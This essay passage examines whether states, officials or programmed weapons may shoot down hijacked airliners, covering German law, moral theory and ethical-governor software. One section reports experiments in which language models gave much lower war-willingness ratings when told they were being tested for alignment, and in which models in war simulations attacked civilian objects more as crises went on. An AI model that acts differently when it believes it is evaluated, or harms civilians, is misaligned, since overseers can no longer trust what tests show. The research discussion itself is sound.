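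Hofmann has a point, because a parliament has months to decide, can question experts and answers to voters, while a pilot has only moments and can see very little. In January 2007 the interior minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, planned to restore the power by amending the constitution, according to DW's *Shooting Down Planes?* (2007). The amendment, which parliament never passed, would have created a "de facto defense situation" in which the armed forces could fire.

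But lawmakers can also use a statute to avoid responsibility. According to the German monthly Blätter, some of those who voted for the 2005 act said they had agreed to the law but not to killing the passengers. Others said they had wanted exactly that. The first group's position was not quite contradictory, because the act also covered planes without passengers, but it left the minister alone to decide about planes with passengers, the only hard case.

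*Defending the Indefensible*, a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, objects to any statute authorising the shooting down of a hijacked airliner. It accepts that the passengers' deaths are a side effect and that saving enough people would justify them. But it argues that a statute would make the killing seem normal, so an official who orders the shot should have no law to point to and should "confront her own conscience and face the consequences".

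Dorf on Law also derives a power for officials to fire from the state's constitutional duty to protect life. That is hard to reconcile with official disobedience, which makes sense only if the law really forbids firing. An official who had that power would not be breaking the law and would have little to answer for.

### Justification and excuse

What the official has to answer for depends on whether the law treats the killing as justified or merely excused. A justified act, such as breaking into a locked hut to survive a blizzard, is permissible. An excused act is wrong, but the law does not fully blame or punish the person who did it, such as a witness who lies in court because kidnappers are holding her daughter.

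The distinction between justification and excuse matters in a chain of command. If shooting down the airliner is justified, the controllers and the pilot may help the minister do it, but if it is only excused, they are helping with a wrong and each needs their own excuse.

The German criminal code offers little justification or excuse for shooting down a hijacked airliner. Its justification of necessity requires the protected interest to substantially outweigh the one harmed, and most German lawyers deny that anyone may weigh lives in this way. Its written excuse covers only people who save themselves, a relative or someone close to them, so it does not help a pilot who saves strangers in an office tower. That leaves an unwritten excuse called supra-legal emergency, whose limits are still unsettled. German lawyers developed it after the Second World War, largely in response to the trials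 of doctors who had given up some patients to the Nazi killing programme to save others.

The legal theorist Malcolm Thorburn argues that no official could be justified in shooting down the plane once the state itself may not do it. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. People who have a justification do more than escape blame. They exercise a power, on the state's behalf, to decide that an act which is normally a crime may go ahead.
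2. Nobody can exercise on the state's behalf a power that the state lacks.
3. The German state has no power to kill innocent passengers.
4. So neither the minister nor the pilot can be justified in killing them.

The first premise is the controversial one. Thorburn thinks a passer-by who breaks down a door to rescue someone from a fire is standing in for the fire brigade, while a critic would say the rescue would be permissible even if there were no state. If the critic is right, a constitution can limit what officials may do without settling what it is permissible for anyone to do. Thorburn's argument rules out telling pilots beforehand that they may fire, but it allows that a pilot who fires may have an excuse, so it does not rule out mercy.

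### Dirty hands

Michael Walzer tried to explain how an official could be right to act and still be guilty. In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), he describes a politician who has to decide whether to have a captured rebel leader tortured. The rebel probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the city, and they will go off within a day. The politician believes torture is wrong and orders it anyway. Walzer thinks this may be the right decision, that the politician has still committed a moral crime, and that a good person in this position would feel guilty.

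The passengers' position helps explain why people might be blamed for doing what they ought to have done. The minister owed the passengers protection and killed them, and they kept their claim to that protection even though there were more people on the ground and the minister had no better option. But this supports an apology and compensation for their families more clearly than prison.

Walzer himself wanted a penalty. He admired the assassins in a play by Albert Camus, who kill for a cause they think just and accept execution as their punishment. But he also saw that, although the state punishes protesters who break the law for moral reasons, there is usually nobody to punish rulers who break moral rules for reasons of state.

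*Chaos and Rules* (2003), by the legal scholar Oren Gross, proposes that officials facing a catastrophe may act outside the law if they believe it necessary, but must openly admit what they have done. The public then decides how to respond. Prosecutors can bring charges or decline to, a jury can acquit, a president can pardon, and parliament can pass an act of indemnity. The law they broke stays in force for later cases. Since officials cannot know how the public will respond, Gross expects them to break the law only when they are very sure it is necessary.

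This works only if the outcome of the trial is uncertain. If everyone expects an acquittal, the ban becomes an informal permission that no parliament has debated. If everyone expects a life sentence, hardly anyone will act, and those who do may be reckless rather than conscientious. Confidence is also weak evidence that a decision is right. On 11 September 2001, Vice President Cheney was apparently sure enough to authorise force against what turned out to be a medical helicopter. If it had been shot down, a trial afterwards would not have saved its crew.

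### The minister who said he would give the order

Germany came close to testing official disobedience in September 2007, when its defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, told the magazine *Focus* that he would order a hijacked plane shot down if there were no other way to protect people. He had said in 2006 that he would rely on supra-legal emergency. He wanted the constitution clarified, but the governing coalition could not agree on how, according to DW's *Breach of Constitution?* (2007).

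The Greens called for his dismissal, and groups representing the pilots who would have had to fire also objected. DW's *Fighting Terrorism* (2007) reports that Bernhard Gertz, head of the armed forces association, advised pilots not to carry out such an order "no matter who gives it". Guido Steinberg, a security researcher quoted in the same article, pointed out that a pilot who obeyed would take on personal legal responsibility, and predicted that no pilot would obey. A spokesman for the pilots' union also claimed a right to disobey illegal orders, according to DW's *Pilots of the German air force are threatening to refuse* (2007).

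Jung told *Focus* that he and the air force leadership had decided that only pilots willing to carry out the order should fly. An officer in an air defence centre told a newspaper much the same, adding that a refusal was "not conceivable" because of what had been agreed beforehand. When the Greens asked about this in parliament, the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2008) denied that anyone had questioned pilots about what they would do. Asked whether soldiers would have to obey an order to shoot, it replied only that the defence minister gives lawful orders. The government was avoiding the question, because a minister needs to invoke a supra-legal emergency only if the order is unlawful.

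A minister needs a pilot to shoot down a plane, though Walzer and Gross mostly write as if a single official were struggling alone with his conscience. Either the pilot independently decides to break the law too, which the minister cannot count on, or the ministry arranges the pilot's cooperation beforehand. If Jung's account was true, he had made such an arrangement, quietly turning official disobedience into prior authorisation without a vote in parliament.

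The current government has distanced itself from Jung and, at least in public, favours strict obedience to the law. In 2026 it rehearsed a hijacking with a real aircraft that crossed Germany from south to north, possibly towards a large public event. The cabinet, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, took the urgent decisions, and two Eurofighters escorted the plane to a landing, according to osna.fm's *German Government Conducts Complex Drill to Counter Civilian Aircraft Kidnapping Threat*. A spokesman then said that the law against shooting down a hijacked passenger plane was "unequivocal" and declined to comment on Jung's statement, as osna.fm's *German Government Bans Shooting Down Hijacked Civilian Aircraft, Citing Constitutional Law* reports.

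### What theatre audiences decide

Von Schirach's *Terror*, which opened in Berlin in 2015, is about official disobedience. The pilot, Major Lars Koch, is tried for murder. By the time of the London production, 330,861 people around the world had voted, 201,705 (61 per cent) for acquittal and 129,156 for conviction, according to the Lyric theatre's page *Guilty. Not Guilty. What's already been decided…*. Von Schirach told The Theatre Times that he was surprised by how many people sided with the prosecution.

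German television showed a film version to 6.88 million viewers in October 2016. Stuhlmann (2019) reports in *An Examination of the Legal Question of Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* that 86.9 per cent of those who voted chose to acquit.

The television result came from viewers who chose to watch and then to phone in or vote online, though Stuhlmann presents it as a decision by the German people. A random sample as large as the theatre vote would be accurate to within about 0.2 percentage points. The theatre and television results differ by 26 points, so who votes and what they have just watched must matter far more than the number of voters.

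The ballot also offers only "guilty" and "not guilty". Someone who thinks Koch did the right thing and someone who thinks he did wrong but should not go to prison both vote "not guilty", so the votes don't show how many people thought the shot was justified and how many thought it was only excusable. The shot in the play also saves far more people per victim than the one in the airliner case.

An acquittal also does not mean that voters want a law like the one of 2005. They can consistently reject a law that permits the shot and still acquit the pilot who fires it, and Gross's procedure allows for this.

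### Other countries and the Chicago Convention

Several states have chosen to authorise force in advance, though not always by statute. Slovakia legislated detailed rules in 2006. According to Zaoralová's *Taking Human Lives in Extreme Situations of Terrorist Attacks*, the Czech Republic relies on ministry rules based on a classified government document, under which the defence minister, a deputy or the commander-in-chief may authorise force. France makes its prime minister responsible for air defence under a 1975 act that does not mention hijacked airliners. Song writes for the NATO Association of Canada that the United States has no official policy like the German act of 2005, but that its fighter pilots practise for a shootdown up to four times a week.

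Czech courts seem to accept weighing lives as a justification. In a 1980 case, a father had threatened to kill his daughter and her three younger siblings unless she strangled her grandmother. The Slovak supreme court of the time held that sacrificing one person to save several can be acceptable in principle, though not if the killer is only trying to save herself. Zaoralová concludes that Czech law would justify shooting down the plane, but finds it unclear whether officials may use this defence or only private individuals. Because Czech officials may do only what the law authorises, a private person might be justified where the state is not, which Thorburn thinks impossible.

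International law also contains a general ban. In May 1984, eight months after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, the parties to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation adopted Article 3 bis, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and not to endanger the people aboard during an interception. The article did not take effect until 1998.

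The article does not affect states' rights under the UN Charter, including the right to self-defence against an armed attack. The German government said in 2008 that a hijacked plane could trigger this right if another state was behind the hijacking or if international terrorism had reached a sufficient scale. A lone hijacker with a private grudge would presumably not trigger it, even if the attack killed just as many people.

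Stuhlmann found no case of a state shooting down a hijacked passenger plane. States have shot down airliners that strayed or looked suspicious, and their behaviour afterwards gives little reason to expect officials to confess. Bulgaria killed 58 people on an Israeli airliner in 1955, denied responsibility and eventually paid compensation. In 1973 Israel shot down a lost Libyan airliner that had ignored warning shots, killing 108 people. Israel said it had suspected a spy flight, and made a payment without admitting liability.

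### The German law of 2026

Germany has now brought back prior authorisation, but only for aircraft with nobody aboard. The Federal Constitutional Court removed one obstacle in 2012 by accepting that the armed forces could use military weapons at home in a catastrophic emergency. After a rise in drone sightings, the government drafted a new section 15a of the Aviation Security Act. It allows the armed forces to use weapons, jammers and similar means against unmanned aircraft to prevent an especially grave accident. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025) requires that the circumstances indicate an attack on people or a critical facility, and that no other means can stop it. Parliament passed the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026, and the chamber of the federal states let it through on 6 March.

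The same law changes who decides. Previously, if the danger was confined to one federal state, the defence minister had to approve a deployment personally, in consultation with the interior minister. Now the defence ministry decides, and it can delegate the decision. The government mentions the head of the air force as a possible delegate and says it made the change to speed up decisions.

The wording of this change is not limited to drones, so an officer could apparently send fighters to divert an airliner or fire warning shots if only one federal state was in danger. Still, nobody may order the fighters to shoot the airliner down.

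Some people want to treat more drone incidents as national defence, which would give the armed forces a larger role. Groh (2026), in *Im Zweifel ist alles Verteidigung*, thinks this is unnecessary as long as the police and the armed forces practise together.

The law does not mention automated weapons, but the government's argument that a minister would take too long to respond to a drone could easily be extended to them, since an officer may take too long to respond to a hundred. A state could accept such a weapon without authorising anyone's death, provided the weapon can reliably distinguish a drone from a small plane with a pilot on board.

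### Whether programming is authorising in advance

An airliner has people aboard, so a machine that might shoot it down raises the problem that the drone law avoids:

1. Official disobedience requires a real ban, and a person who decides to break it in a particular case.
2. A machine fires only if people have already given it a rule, or a freedom to judge, that covers the case.
3. If the state approves that rule or freedom, it has permitted the killing in advance.
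4. So a state that wants official disobedience cannot hand the decision to a machine. It can only authorise the machine to fire or program it to hold fire.

The German transport ministry's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, met the same difficulty in drawing up twenty rules for self-driving cars, published in 2017. It observed that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court judges that afterwards, taking the special circumstances into account. The commission concluded that such judgements cannot readily be turned into general rules beforehand, or into software. A programmer who made a car act as that driver did would not reproduce the circumstances that excused the driver.

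The commission thought that software that generally reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable, but it forbade any distinction by age, sex or health, and any sacrifice of people who had no part in creating the risk. A general rule of this kind can lower everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in the accident, much like the islanders' agreement about the rescue ship. The commission could not fully agree about cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many will survive, which is the situation in the airliner case if the passengers are doomed.

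Carmakers also have an excuse that air forces lack. Somebody has to choose what a car does when it can no longer avoid a collision, even if the choice is only to brake in a straight line. A missile battery needs no rule for airliners, because it can hold fire.

A state might reply that its rule can leave the exception to a person, so that the machine never fires at an aircraft with passengers but a minister can override it and answer for this afterwards. This seems right for an ordinary weapon, since any fighter can shoot down an airliner and nobody thinks that building the fighter authorised this. But an override designed for the purpose, with a drill for using it, would be very like Jung's hand-picked pilots. And if engineers leave out the override, they make it physically impossible to break the rule, which removes the choice that Walzer and Gross wanted to preserve.

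An override would even make it simpler for the minister to break the law, since a willing pilot would no longer be needed. One identifiable person would break the law and face trial, but nobody would be in a position to refuse the order. On 11 September, officers held back the order to engage because they were unsure, and a machine would not have hesitated in that way.

Another reply is that the programmers could break the law themselves and answer for it. But if they admit to the rule as soon as they install it, the government must either remove it or authorise it by leaving it in place. If they keep it secret until a plane comes down, they will have deceived everyone for months or years, whereas Gross demands openness. Their excuse would also be weak, because they wrote the rule calmly, for planes they knew nothing about. ntv's *Flugzeug darf nach falschem Entführungsalarm wieder fliegen*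 (2026) reports that in October 2026 a faulty radio and a wrong code set off a major police operation in Nuremberg over a hijacking that had not happened. A programmer might have chosen conditions like radio silence and a hijack code for the rule.

If the machine decides for itself when to fire, the people who approve it may say that they authorised its judgement and not the killing. The members of parliament made the same disclaimer in 2005, and it is no more convincing here. The people approving the machine can test it on a thousand simulated hijackings before they connect it to a missile. If it fires at a full airliner in 300 of them, they know that approving it means authorising it to kill passengers in some hijackings.

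The argument therefore succeeds against anyone who wants to keep the ban and also wants a machine to be able to break it. It is no objection to people like Hofmann, who think parliament should authorise the shot anyway. They might even prefer a written rule to a minister's conscience, because voters can read and challenge the rule before anyone dies. They would lose that advantage if the rule were secret, as the Czech government's document on hijacked aircraft is.

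## Whether the moral judgement can be written as a program

A state that authorised a machine to shoot down an airliner would have to specify when the machine should fire. Legislators can require force to be proportionate and let officials decide what that means in each case, but a program needs a procedure that ends in either firing or holding fire. Researchers have built several such procedures, mostly for simulated drones, trolleys and delivery robots.

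### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed the best-known one, the ethical governor, with US Army funding in the late 2000s. It sits between the software that steers an armed robot and the robot's weapons, and it can block any shot the software proposes. They named it after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The governor allows a shot only if it meets four conditions:

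1. The robot is sure enough of its target. Its sensors assign each object a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a degree of certainty. People set the minimum certainty before the mission.
2. No prohibition applies. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the orders for the mission, and a single match blocks the shot.
3. At least one obligation applies, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. The robot never fires merely because nothing forbids it.
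4. The expected harm to civilians is acceptable given the military value of the target.

The prototype used a table for the fourth condition. People ranked the target's military necessity from 1 to 5, and the program sorted the expected civilian harm into none, low, medium or high. Rank 1 justified no harm, rank 2 justified low harm, ranks 3 and 4 justified medium harm, and only rank 5 justified high harm. The designers said these values were purely hypothetical.

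The governor was tested on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because cemeteries count as cultural landmarks. In another, a rank 2 enemy convoy stands between a hospital, a full apartment building and a parked taxi. The program searches for a point from which to release a 500-pound bomb. The point it finds would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The table lists low harm as acceptable for a rank 2 target, so the drone attacks.

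The people in the taxi are in the same position as the child in the strike case, in that the program only classifies their deaths as acceptable.

The search can also miss a less harmful weapon. It starts with the most effective weapon, finds the least harmful release point for it, and tries a weaker weapon only if the harm is still too high. So it could choose a bomb that kills the child without checking whether a smaller missile would spare her, although the doctrine of double effect requires people to look for less harmful alternatives. A programmer could easily make the program compare all the weapons. But in the prototype the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and a Hellfire missile had 20 per cent, so somebody would have to decide how much of the chance of success to give up to spare the child.

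When the technology writer Hyman asked Arkin whether the Pentagon would use the design, Arkin said that researchers hand in such a project and "get little or no feedback".

### Casualty cut-offs

Armed forces already use a procedure much like the fourth condition, though people carry out most of the steps. In the US military's version, called collateral damage estimation, analysts draw a circle around the aim point to show how far the weapon could do harm and look for civilian buildings inside it. If they find any, they consider another weapon, fuse or angle of attack. If that doesn't solve the problem, they estimate how many civilians would die, using the size of the buildings and tables of how many people such buildings usually hold by day and by night.

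They then compare the estimate with a cut-off for the operation. If the estimate is higher, the officer in charge must refer the strike to a more senior commander for approval, in some cases to the defence secretary or the president. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, said the cut-off then was 30.

The cut-off determines only who decides whether to strike. A senior commander may approve a strike with 40 expected deaths, and a junior one may refuse a strike with two. The cut-off is also based only on the deaths a strike would cause, so two strikes that would each kill one civilian go to the same officer even if one would save 20 people and the other 2,000.

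The estimate can also miss people. A 2009 instruction from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff excludes anyone whose presence nobody could have predicted, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. The child in the blast zone counts if she lives in the house next door, but may not if she is walking home from school. An officer who sees her on the video feed can still stop the strike, while a program that used only the estimate would not account for her.

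### Double effect as a proof

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, tried to program a moral principle instead of a military procedure. Their program receives a list of logical statements about a situation and uses automated proof to test a proposed act. The act passes if:

- nothing forbids it
- its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a fixed amount, which they call γ (gamma)
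- the agent intends at least one good effect and none of the bad ones
- no bad effect is a means to a good one

The last condition is the difficult one, and the program uses a simple test for it. It deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect would still happen. If not, the program classes the bad effect as a means to the good one.

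The program was tested on two trolley cases. In both, a trolley is heading for two people. The agent can save them in the first case by switching the trolley onto a track where it will kill a third person, and in the second by pushing a third person in front of it. The program removes the third person from each case and checks whether the two would still survive. They would in the switching case, because the trolley still misses them, but not in the pushing case, because nothing stops it. The program therefore permits switching and forbids pushing, as most people do. Each stage of the calculation took about a second or less, so speed would not be a problem with ten minutes left.

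The programmers wrote that the agent ought to save the two people, and the program inferred the agent's intention from that rather than discovering it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that nobody could run their test on a system whose workings are hidden. One could ask such a system what it intends, but would then have to trust its answer.

The programmers also set the weights. Each death counts as −1 and γ is 0.5, so saving two people by killing one is good enough. But γ is a difference between lives saved and lives lost, whereas the threshold weight *k* is a ratio, so they can lead to different verdicts when the numbers are large. With a γ of 10, the program would permit killing one person to save 12, but also killing 1,000 people to save 1,011. Hardly anyone who believes in a constraint against killing would accept the second. The programmers could fix this by counting each death the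 agent causes as *k* deaths, but they would first have to know the value of *k*.

The program had no way to handle uncertainty either. *Strength Factors* (2017) proposes an uncertainty system for the same family of logics.

### The airliner in three programs

In the airliner case, the double-effect program's verdict depends on how the programmers describe the passengers. Suppose they list each passenger by name and define the good effect as the survival of the people on the ground. The program deletes every statement about the passengers. In the description that remains, an empty plane is flying towards the target, the missile destroys it, and the people on the ground still survive. The program therefore treats the passengers' deaths as a side effect and permits the shot.

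Suppose the programmers describe the bad effect as the death of "the occupants of the plane" and the good effect as "the plane has been stopped". Both descriptions mention the plane, so the program deletes it along with the occupants. The good effect is then impossible, because there is no plane to stop, so the program concludes that the deaths are a means and forbids the shot. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord warn that their definition gives unintuitive results when the two effects involve the same object, as they do here. The problem of closeness remains, and whoever writes the description settles it, perhaps without noticing.

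With a casualty cut-off of 30, the case would go up the chain until it reached the minister. For a program to make the decision itself, somebody would have to replace the cut-off with a minimum ratio, *k*. The airliner's ratio is about 6.7 to 1, so the program would fire if that person set *k* to 5 and hold fire if they set it to 10.

The ethical governor holds fire at once if someone has entered the Chicago Convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft. Suppose instead that they have left out the ban, ordered the weapon to engage renegade aircraft near certain sites, and given these aircraft the highest rank of military necessity. Whether the governor fires then depends only on whether the estimated probability of an attack meets a required minimum. If the software's estimate is 0.9, the governor fires when the minimum is 0.85 and holds fire when it is 0.95. People choose the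 minimum and also supply the assumed rate of real attacks, which largely determines the 0.9 estimate.

Each program gives a definite verdict, and a person could reverse it by changing one entry. The programs can still be useful because they give the same answer to the same inputs, even when the people involved are tired. But philosophers and judges have long argued about what these entries should be, and more computing power will not settle that.

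### Learning from a moral judge

Perhaps a machine could learn the entries from examples. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a simulated agent that learns which facts are moral reasons and which reasons take priority. The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. Sometimes people stand in its way, and it could knock them into the river. Sometimes people fall in and will drown unless the agent rescues them.

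At first the agent may ignore someone who is drowning. A "moral judge" then tells the agent that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds a rule linking a person in the water to a duty to rescue. It learns the rule against pushing people off the bridge in the same way. When it cannot obey both rules, it learns from the judge's feedback which one comes first. A separate part of the software makes sure the agent acts on the duties it has inferred.

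This is more flexible than the governor, since nobody has to list every rule in advance, and anyone can read the rules the agent has learned. The agent shows that a machine can learn moral priorities from feedback, but the judge in the experiments was itself a program with fixed rules, so somebody had already written those priorities down.

An agent can also learn the wrong thing from the feedback. Dargasz suggests that an agent is arguably reasoning soundly if it has learned to put rescue first and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. Unless the agent can then pull both people out of the water, most people would call that killing one person to save one. Hörnle and the German Federal Constitutional Court also disagree over the priority between killing and failing to save in the airliner case, so an agent would learn to fire if Hörnle trained it but not if the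 Court did.

A machine that learns from its mistakes may also kill people while it learns. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it. To learn about airliners this way, a machine would first have to shoot one down, or practise on simulations and treat them as real.

### What language models answer

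A large language model trained on vast amounts of human writing will discuss the airliner case without being given a rule, a table or a value for *k*. Recent experiments have tested how such models make decisions about war.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a national leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. They included recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The prompt described the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost each as low or high, giving 32 combinations. Each model rated its willingness to go to war from 0 to 100, ten times for each combination. It then repeated the process with "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start of the prompt, producing 12,800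 ratings in all.

The sentence contains nothing about the war, but average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3. Willingness fell in all 20 models, by 5.4 points in Gemini 3.5 Flash and by 26.8 in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose average dropped almost to zero.

The extra sentence also changed which fact mattered most. Without it, the probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, but with it, the number of civilian victims had the largest effect on 12. The models mainly gave less weight to success and domestic support, while the average weight they gave to civilian victims, relative to the spread of their answers, hardly changed.

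This is a serious problem for anyone trying to work out a model's implied *k* by giving it a thousand simulated hijackings. The testers would learn how the model behaves in tests, but it might behave differently when connected to a missile battery. Chupilkin adds that the result does not show that any model was deceiving anyone. People also behave differently when they know an examiner is watching, but an air force knows a good deal about how its officers behave outside exams and has no comparable experience of a model deciding whether to shoot down an airliner.

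The experiment has limits. Few real prompts would contain such a blunt sentence, and a leader can decline to start a war, whereas innocent people die in the airliner case whatever the minister does. The prompts also described the number of victims only as "low" or "high", so nobody can calculate a value for *k* from the models' answers.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted for countries in conflict and chose targets. It ran 90 simulated crises, each lasting several turns. All three models breached the laws of war by attacking civilian objects, at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation and Gemini averaged 0.90.

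Drinkall also scored strikes by the civilian deaths they would cause, using a scale modelled on the casualty values in military doctrine. The average score rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 late, so the models accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on. A human staff might well do the same, though a fixed rule would not. This should worry people who hope that a machine will stay calm under pressure.

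All three models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. The differences between these three still support Drinkall's conclusion that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. A government that picked LLaMA over Gemini would in effect be picking a lower *k* without any minister seeing the number.

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of military decisions from anonymised historical conflicts. They warn against using it for real deployments or tactical planning. None of these experiments tested a model on the airliner case, so they are evidence about how stable the models' judgement is, not about whether a model would fire.

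### Whether moral judgement can be codified

Some philosophers think that all these projects must fail, however good the engineering. In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published an argument against autonomous weapons that was meant to hold even if the weapons never misidentified anyone. Its first part runs:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, that is, reduce it to a complete list of rules.
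2. Nobody can do this.
3. So no machine can exercise moral judgement.

The second premise comes mainly from John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy. McDowell argued that however carefully people draw up a moral code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Dancy thinks that moral judgement does not rest on general principles at all, because a fact that counts for an act in one situation can count against it in another. Purves and his co-authors add that many defenders of moral theories, including John Stuart Mill, also thought that applying a theory requires judgement.

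The airliner case suggests why this is plausible. Suppose a rule covers radio silence, course, speed, warning shots and distance from the target, but not text messages. Then a passenger texts that they have overpowered the hijackers but cannot work the radio and are trying to turn the plane around. A sensible officer would see at once that this might change the decision, and would also wonder whether a hijacker had sent the message. A rule about messages can be added, but the next unexpected event will be one that the rules still don't cover.

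This shows that a short list of rules will sometimes go wrong, but not that machines cannot do better, because the first premise is doubtful. Nobody gives a language model a list of moral rules, and it could read the text message and raise both possibilities. "Codify" can mean writing principles that a person could read and follow, or producing any program that gives the right answers. McDowell's argument is about readable principles, whereas a machine needs only the program. Purves and his co-authors rely on Hubert Dreyfus, who doubted that formal rules could reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. That was a strong objection to programs in which people wrote every rule by hand, but it is much weaker now that models learn from examples.

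A defender of the argument could say that language models only imitate moral judgement, and that Chupilkin's results show how shallow the imitation is, because an irrelevant sentence should not change how much the chance of success matters. This is a fair criticism of current models, but Purves and his co-authors wanted an objection that would apply to every future machine.

Learning from examples also has a drawback. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system based on machine learning is typically opaque even to experts, who do not know which patterns it has found. Parliament can debate a rule that sets *k* at 5, but not the billions of numbers inside a language model.

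In 2014 David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission which concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, he writes that generative AI has changed his mind. He argues that an officer's questions about civilian casualties, confidence and time are about trade-offs, "not mystical intuitions". He says commanders could assign weights to these factors, and the machine would log the weights so that people could check and challenge them later.

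Omand's proposal works for something like the ethical governor, where the weights are entries in a table. It is harder to see how it works for language models, the technology that changed his mind, because they have no setting for the value of a civilian life. Chupilkin could only estimate the models' weights from their answers, and those weights changed with the prompt. If engineers add a separate module with fixed weights to make the final decision, they can log the decision properly, but the module is again a list of rules, so McDowell's objection applies.

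### Acting for the right reasons

The second part of the argument by Purves and his co-authors grants that a machine might make the same decisions as the best human officer:

1. Whoever makes life-and-death decisions in war ought to act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states that machines lack, such as believing that something counts in favour of an act.
3. So there is something wrong with letting machines make these decisions, even if they decide correctly.

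They support the first premise with the example of a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war perfectly but is not moved by any moral reason. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to fight, and just as uneasy about sending a racist soldier who shoots only legitimate targets but does so out of hatred. If motives matter in these cases, a weapon with no motives should also trouble us.

The obvious reply is that many ordinary soldiers do not meet this standard. They may fire from fear or anger, or because someone told them to. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. On this view, the argument favours human soldiers only if they are ideal. Purves and his co-authors had partly anticipated this reply. They accept that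 some sociopaths will get into any army, but think this is different from a policy of sending large numbers of them to war.

That distinction is reasonable, but it does not answer the point about hatred. A machine has neither right nor cruel reasons, though it may have learned patterns from people who had cruel ones. It is not clear that killing for no reason is worse than killing for a bad one, and people at risk of being killed would probably care more about which happens less often.

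The second premise may be true of current machines, but it matters less if somebody else's reasons can count instead. A cruise missile has no reasons, and people judge the attack by the reasons of those who launched it. The same goes for a weapon that applies a rule. A weapon that judges for itself is a harder case, because the people who deployed it perhaps had no reasons for killing these particular passengers. Ministers also appoint commanders without knowing whom they will kill, but a commander then has reasons of his own, which Purves and his co-authors think the machine lacks.

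They also concede that their objection can be outweighed. A landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians would be open to the objection, because it would choose its victims without having the right reasons. An ordinary landmine would not be, because it blows up whoever steps on it and does not choose at all. But they accept that the discriminating mine would be an improvement in other ways, and that autonomous weapons might be acceptable overall if the weapons made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers.

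That concession removes most of the objection in the airliner case. If a machine were even slightly less likely than a minister to shoot down a harmless plane with 150 people aboard, its lack of proper motives would be a strange reason to prefer the minister. Motives matter more when the two would perform equally well.

Other philosophers reject the argument outright. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, calls it unsound, and *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* holds that neither part of it shows autonomous weapons to be wrong in principle. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom made the original argument, have since tried a different approach in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They admit that critics have struggled to explain why it matters whether a human or a machine kills a combatant. They argue that soldiers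 give up their right not to be attacked only to other humans, because machines cannot understand the value of a human life. Even if this is right about war, it does not apply to the passengers or the child, who have not given up that right to anyone.

### Whether rare dilemmas are a fair test

Engineers may feel that so much attention to a hijacked airliner is misplaced. Air forces deal with aircraft that don't answer the radio every month and may not face a real renegade airliner for decades. A system that quickly recognised a mistyped frequency would be useful even if it could not sensibly weigh 150 passengers against 1,000 people on the ground. Nobody tests new doctors by asking whether they would kill one patient to save five. Omand makes a similar point about weapons in general. He expects there will always be difficult cases, but thinks machines with explicit weights would probably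 make fewer errors than people under pressure.

This is a convincing defence of machines that advise. A program that identifies faulty radios can refer anything alarming to a person, and nobody needs to know its *k*. The argument also shows why a high score on trolley problems would be a bad reason to buy a weapon, since the facts in those problems are given.

A weapon that can fire without human approval is different, because it will either fire or hold fire when the rare case arrives, even if its rules never mention airliners. It will follow whatever rules it has for large, silent aircraft flying towards a city, though those rules were written with other situations in mind. Holding fire whenever no rule clearly applies, as the ethical governor does, is a good answer, but it is also a moral choice, and the people in the tower could object to it.

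Learning systems also handle rare cases poorly. They do best on situations that resemble their training examples, and almost no examples of hijacked airliners exist. Developers can invent some, but then the machine's judgement depends partly on their guesses about how hijackers behave.

A weapon with a rule for firing on hijacked airliners will also apply that rule to harmless planes, because they can show the same warning signs. It will use the rule to decide whether to fire every time a pilot near a city mistypes a radio frequency, even if no one ever hijacks another plane.

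## How well automated systems identify threats

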